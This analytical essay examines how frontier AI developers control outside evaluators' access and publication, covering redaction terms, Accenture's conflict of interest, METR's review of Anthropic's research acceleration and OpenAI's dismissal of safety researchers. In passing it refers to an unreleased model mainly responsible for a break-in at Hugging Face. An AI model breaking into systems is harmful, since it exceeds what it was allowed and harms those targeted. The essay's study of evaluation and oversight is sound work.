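No American law yet gives outside evaluators a right to test a frontier model, so they have to negotiate with the developer over what they may see and publish. The developer usually has the stronger position. In the earlier hold-up example, it could threaten the evaluator's income, but the contracts and disputes of 2025 and 2026 suggest that control over publication matters at least as much. Even an evaluator that refuses payment, as METR does, can lose months of work if the developer won't let it publish the results.

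### What the developer controls

The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' arrangements for outside testing of their 2025 models, partly from the companies' own answers to a survey. It found nothing on outside testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The other five offered these terms:

| Developer and model | Outside evaluators | Longest access before release | Who decides on publication |
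|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Not stated | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations, including METR | Two to three weeks | OpenAI for tests before release, evaluators for later tests of the public model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Three to five weeks | Google, whose staff wrote the reports |
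| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | More than five weeks | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government research academy | Not stated | Evaluators, once the model is public |

Google and xAI did not name their evaluators, so nobody else could judge how skilled or independent they were. In DeAngelo's terms, Google had outsiders find the problems but decided itself what to report. It collected the evaluators' analyses and raw data, and its own experts then rated how severe the harms were.

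The longest access OpenAI gave outside testers was shorter than the 20 business days the EU Code suggests, and Charnock and colleagues put Anthropic's longest at under a week. Outside testers finished their work on GPT-5 only after OpenAI had deployed it widely inside the company, so their results could still have delayed the public release but not the start of internal use.

Developers also choose which version of a model outsiders test. OpenAI supplied early checkpoints and release candidates of GPT-5, and gave some evaluators a version without safeguards. Google gave outside testers only black-box access to one preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the safety filters off.

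OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the results, which rules out the crudest kind of pressure, but an assessor may still hope for another contract.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 allow an evaluator to publish research based on its work only after OpenAI has approved it in writing. Confidential information includes the terms of the agreement, the evaluator's own work and everything an unreleased model produces. OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after going through it.

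Evaluators can get around this control once a model is public. If OpenAI insists on removing a finding about an early checkpoint, the evaluator can wait for the launch, repeat the test on the public model and publish without permission. This option limits what OpenAI can demand. But evaluators don't have it for a model that the company never releases, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Developers therefore have the most control over publication when a model is unreleased, which is also when outsiders know least about it.

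### Public promises and private negotiations

In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, reported that both companies had been seeking considerable control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two unnamed people who knew about the talks.

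According to these sources, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. The companies mainly feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

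Another person, who knew about earlier dealings with the companies, told Reuters that trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, competitors would value knowing how fast AI is improving a company's research, and the same information would help the public judge how soon more dangerous models may arrive. Even a developer acting in good faith may therefore want to remove the information readers most need.

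Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications, while it reviews and approves reports from new firms until they know its models better. But a week later METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it.

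Anthropic did not use either right, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. METR had agreed to these terms earlier and expected different ones for future work. Still, an unused veto can influence evaluators, because they know about it while they are writing.

OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. The published excerpts of its contracts gave it more control than this, so either its policy changed or its contracts were stricter than its practice.

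Both companies had accepted looser terms that spring. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Embedded evaluators learn more about a company than METR did in the spring, which may explain why the two companies asked for stricter terms in the autumn.

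Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic gave up its veto over publication for the METR team whose arrival it announced on 15 October. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions. METR can therefore publish a conclusion Anthropic dislikes, but Anthropic can redact some of the evidence behind it.

### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

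Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, was already one of its major business partners. Anthropic announced the arrangement on 18 September, the same day the AI Evaluator Forum published its conditions. Accenture's evaluators would work inside Anthropic, where they would attack its newest models, assess the models' alignment and test the company's safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

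The partnership began well before the evaluation work. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude, and that the two companies would develop products together for banks, hospitals and governments. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in the tool's largest deployment.

Anthropic chose Accenture and will fund the evaluations directly. It said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet. Stanciuc adds that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

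Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the problem, but a pooled fund would solve only part of it. Accenture's annual revenue is in the tens of billions of dollars, so even $200 million a year would be far below the 10% or 15% of fees that other professions treat as a threat to independence. Its other business with Anthropic is a bigger concern. Accenture sells help with using Claude, so it could lose customers if it reported that Claude was unsafe, even if Anthropic did not retaliate. Accenture would still have that interest if a government paid for the evaluation.

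Accenture's own investment may also expose it to hold-up. If it spent a quarter of its $1 billion on training and software useful only at Anthropic, it would stand to lose $250 million if the relationship ended. Anthropic would risk losing its largest Claude Code customer. Economists often recommend arrangements in which both sides have something to lose, because neither can then easily exploit the other. But here the public might suffer, since both companies would have a reason to avoid a quarrel over a bad finding.

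The arrangement breaks the Forum's condition that developers do no other significant business with their evaluators. It is also hard to reconcile with the principles Anthropic published on 15 October, under which evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's money, but its software developers use Claude Code heavily, which makes its operational independence doubtful.

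None of this shows that Accenture will soften a report. A large consulting firm can hire and train people faster than the small non-profits, which is useful in a field with only a few hundred specialists. But Accenture would be a more convincing evaluator of a company whose products it didn't sell.

### What METR saw and what readers saw

METR learned a lot from deep access to Anthropic, without taking a fee, when it assessed how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which the staff used mostly to analyse data.

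Anthropic also supplied training metrics, figures on computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was a score that combines many benchmarks. In the main analysis, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up and other changes the rest.

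Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump followed by a return to the old pace could explain the public models' scores alone. The unreleased internal models' scores make that explanation much harder to defend. An outside evaluator who tested only public models could have measured each one perfectly and still missed the acceleration.

Readers can check much less of this than METR could. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence for them. The missing material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, which could help readers judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

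Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep rivals from using the details to speed up their own work. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. There is also a safety argument for them, because telling rivals how to speed up could make the risks worse. But that argument could justify withholding almost any useful fact about the acceleration, and Anthropic decides when it applies. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

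Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and thinks lawmakers should want to see the full report. That would let someone other than METR judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions, and competitors wouldn't see the report as long as Congress kept it secret.

METR's access also let it check what Anthropic had told the public. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

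METR judged that the public report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out that the true figure might well have been above two. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, and METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

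METR was able to publish this comparison despite Anthropic's power to redact, which suggests that power has limits. But METR's review appeared on 5 November, almost three months after the risk report. Companies can train and start using a stronger model in that time, so even an honest correction may arrive too late to affect the decisions it concerns.

METR was exposed to hold-up because it had invested about 27 person-weeks in work specific to one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic had refused to allow publication, a paid firm could still have billed for the same work, but METR had only the report to gain. Refusing a developer's money therefore protects an evaluator from pressure over its budget, but not from pressure over what it can publish.

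### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

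The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how the company had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the rules that OpenAI applied. A company may properly dismiss an employee who gives an evaluator material that the agreement doesn't cover. It could also use a vague confidentiality rule to punish an employee for being too helpful. The dismissals came days after the dates in the Reuters report, but the timing alone doesn't show that the two disputes are connected.

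OpenAI's dismissals could make evaluation harder, whatever the reasons for them. If employees don't know which conversations with evaluators are safe, the cautious ones will say less. An evaluator who is free to publish might then miss a problem because nobody mentioned it. The agreement between a developer and an evaluator could reduce this risk by listing what staff may discuss and protecting those who stay within the list.

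OpenAI and METR did continue to work together, under the agreement they signed in November.

### What evaluators can bargain with

Only a few organisations can do the deepest evaluations, which ought to give good evaluators some bargaining power. Six companies have promised in the White House accord to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but the accord doesn't define who is qualified. A developer that dislikes METR's terms can meet the deadline by hiring almost any firm, so METR can't use the deadline as leverage the way the cleared evaluator did in the earlier example.

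The restriction on working at two companies at once could weaken evaluators further if it applies to whole organisations, because each would depend on a single developer for its embedded work. If it applies only to individuals, an organisation can put a different team in each company. In the earlier calculation, an evaluator with five clients could profit from refusing to hide a finding, while an evaluator with one client never could.

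Evaluators with a strong reputation have more power over developers that want the public to believe them. Anthropic and OpenAI are both seeking enormous valuations from investors, and it would embarrass them if a respected evaluator publicly quit. Offering evaluators terms that fall short of their own promises could also embarrass them, because journalists can compare the two, as Reuters did. Little-known evaluators have less power because they could quit without anyone noticing.

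An evaluator with the right to disclose redactions can warn readers without revealing the secret. The warning is less informative the more often developers redact harmless material. Suppose that 20% of models have a serious fault, and that developers make important redactions in 60% of reports on those models and, to protect ordinary trade secrets, in 30% of reports on the rest. If the evaluator can report only that an important redaction occurred, a reader's estimate of the chance of a serious fault should rise from 20% to 33%. If developers made important redactions in 60% of reports on both groups, the estimate would stay at 20%.

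Developers can therefore make these warnings useless by redacting heavily every time. METR's terms are better than this example because they also let METR say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It would be better still to have a neutral person read the redacted passages and confirm that each one contained a secret.

As a last resort, an evaluator can refuse a developer's terms. METR is in a better position to do this than most, because its funding comes mainly from donations by many foundations and individuals, and it turns down donations even from employees of frontier AI companies. It could still lose a developer's free tokens if it lost that company's goodwill.

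An evaluator's concern for the public can weaken its threat to refuse work. METR may think a heavily redacted report is more useful than none, and a developer that knows this can offer terms just good enough for METR to accept. Evaluators could strengthen their position by agreeing to refuse work that doesn't meet the Forum's conditions. The agreement would hold only if the commercial firms joined it, because otherwise a developer could hire one of them.

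METR's experience with Anthropic, though only one case, suggests that an evaluator can criticise a developer harshly and still be given access again. In May, METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It criticised the company's analysis and the small sample in a survey of Anthropic staff. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access.

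### Signs that a report has been softened

The most direct evidence would be an early draft with a stronger finding than the published report. METR has made this kind of comparison possible at least once. It published two versions of its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix explaining the differences (METR, 2026).

A reader would have to interpret the changes carefully, because developers mostly point out mistakes that make them look bad, so even honest corrections will tend to favour them. A change from "severe" to "moderate" is suspicious if the evaluator gives no new fact to justify it, but less so if the developer has shown that the attack worked only on an obsolete system. Evaluators should therefore publish the developer's comments, or at least explain each change to their conclusions.

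Differences between the private and public versions of a report are also revealing, as the August risk report showed. A second evaluator or a government body with access to both could check whether the material removed from the public version was mainly trade secrets or mainly unfavorable findings. It could also look for patterns over time, such as an evaluator's findings becoming milder shortly before each contract renewal, but with so few reports, such a pattern would take years to establish.

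In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues that this would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Readers who can see the test results can tell when a conclusion is too mild for the evidence, even if they don't know whether anyone pressured the evaluator.

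Publishing evidence and drafts wouldn't expose an evaluator who avoided an awkward question from the start. To make that harder, the evaluator could give a neutral third party its list of planned questions before the visit and its first draft before the developer sees it. The third party could then ask why a question had disappeared. Even this would miss a question the evaluator had been too cautious to write down. Only a second evaluator with the same access would be likely to ask it.
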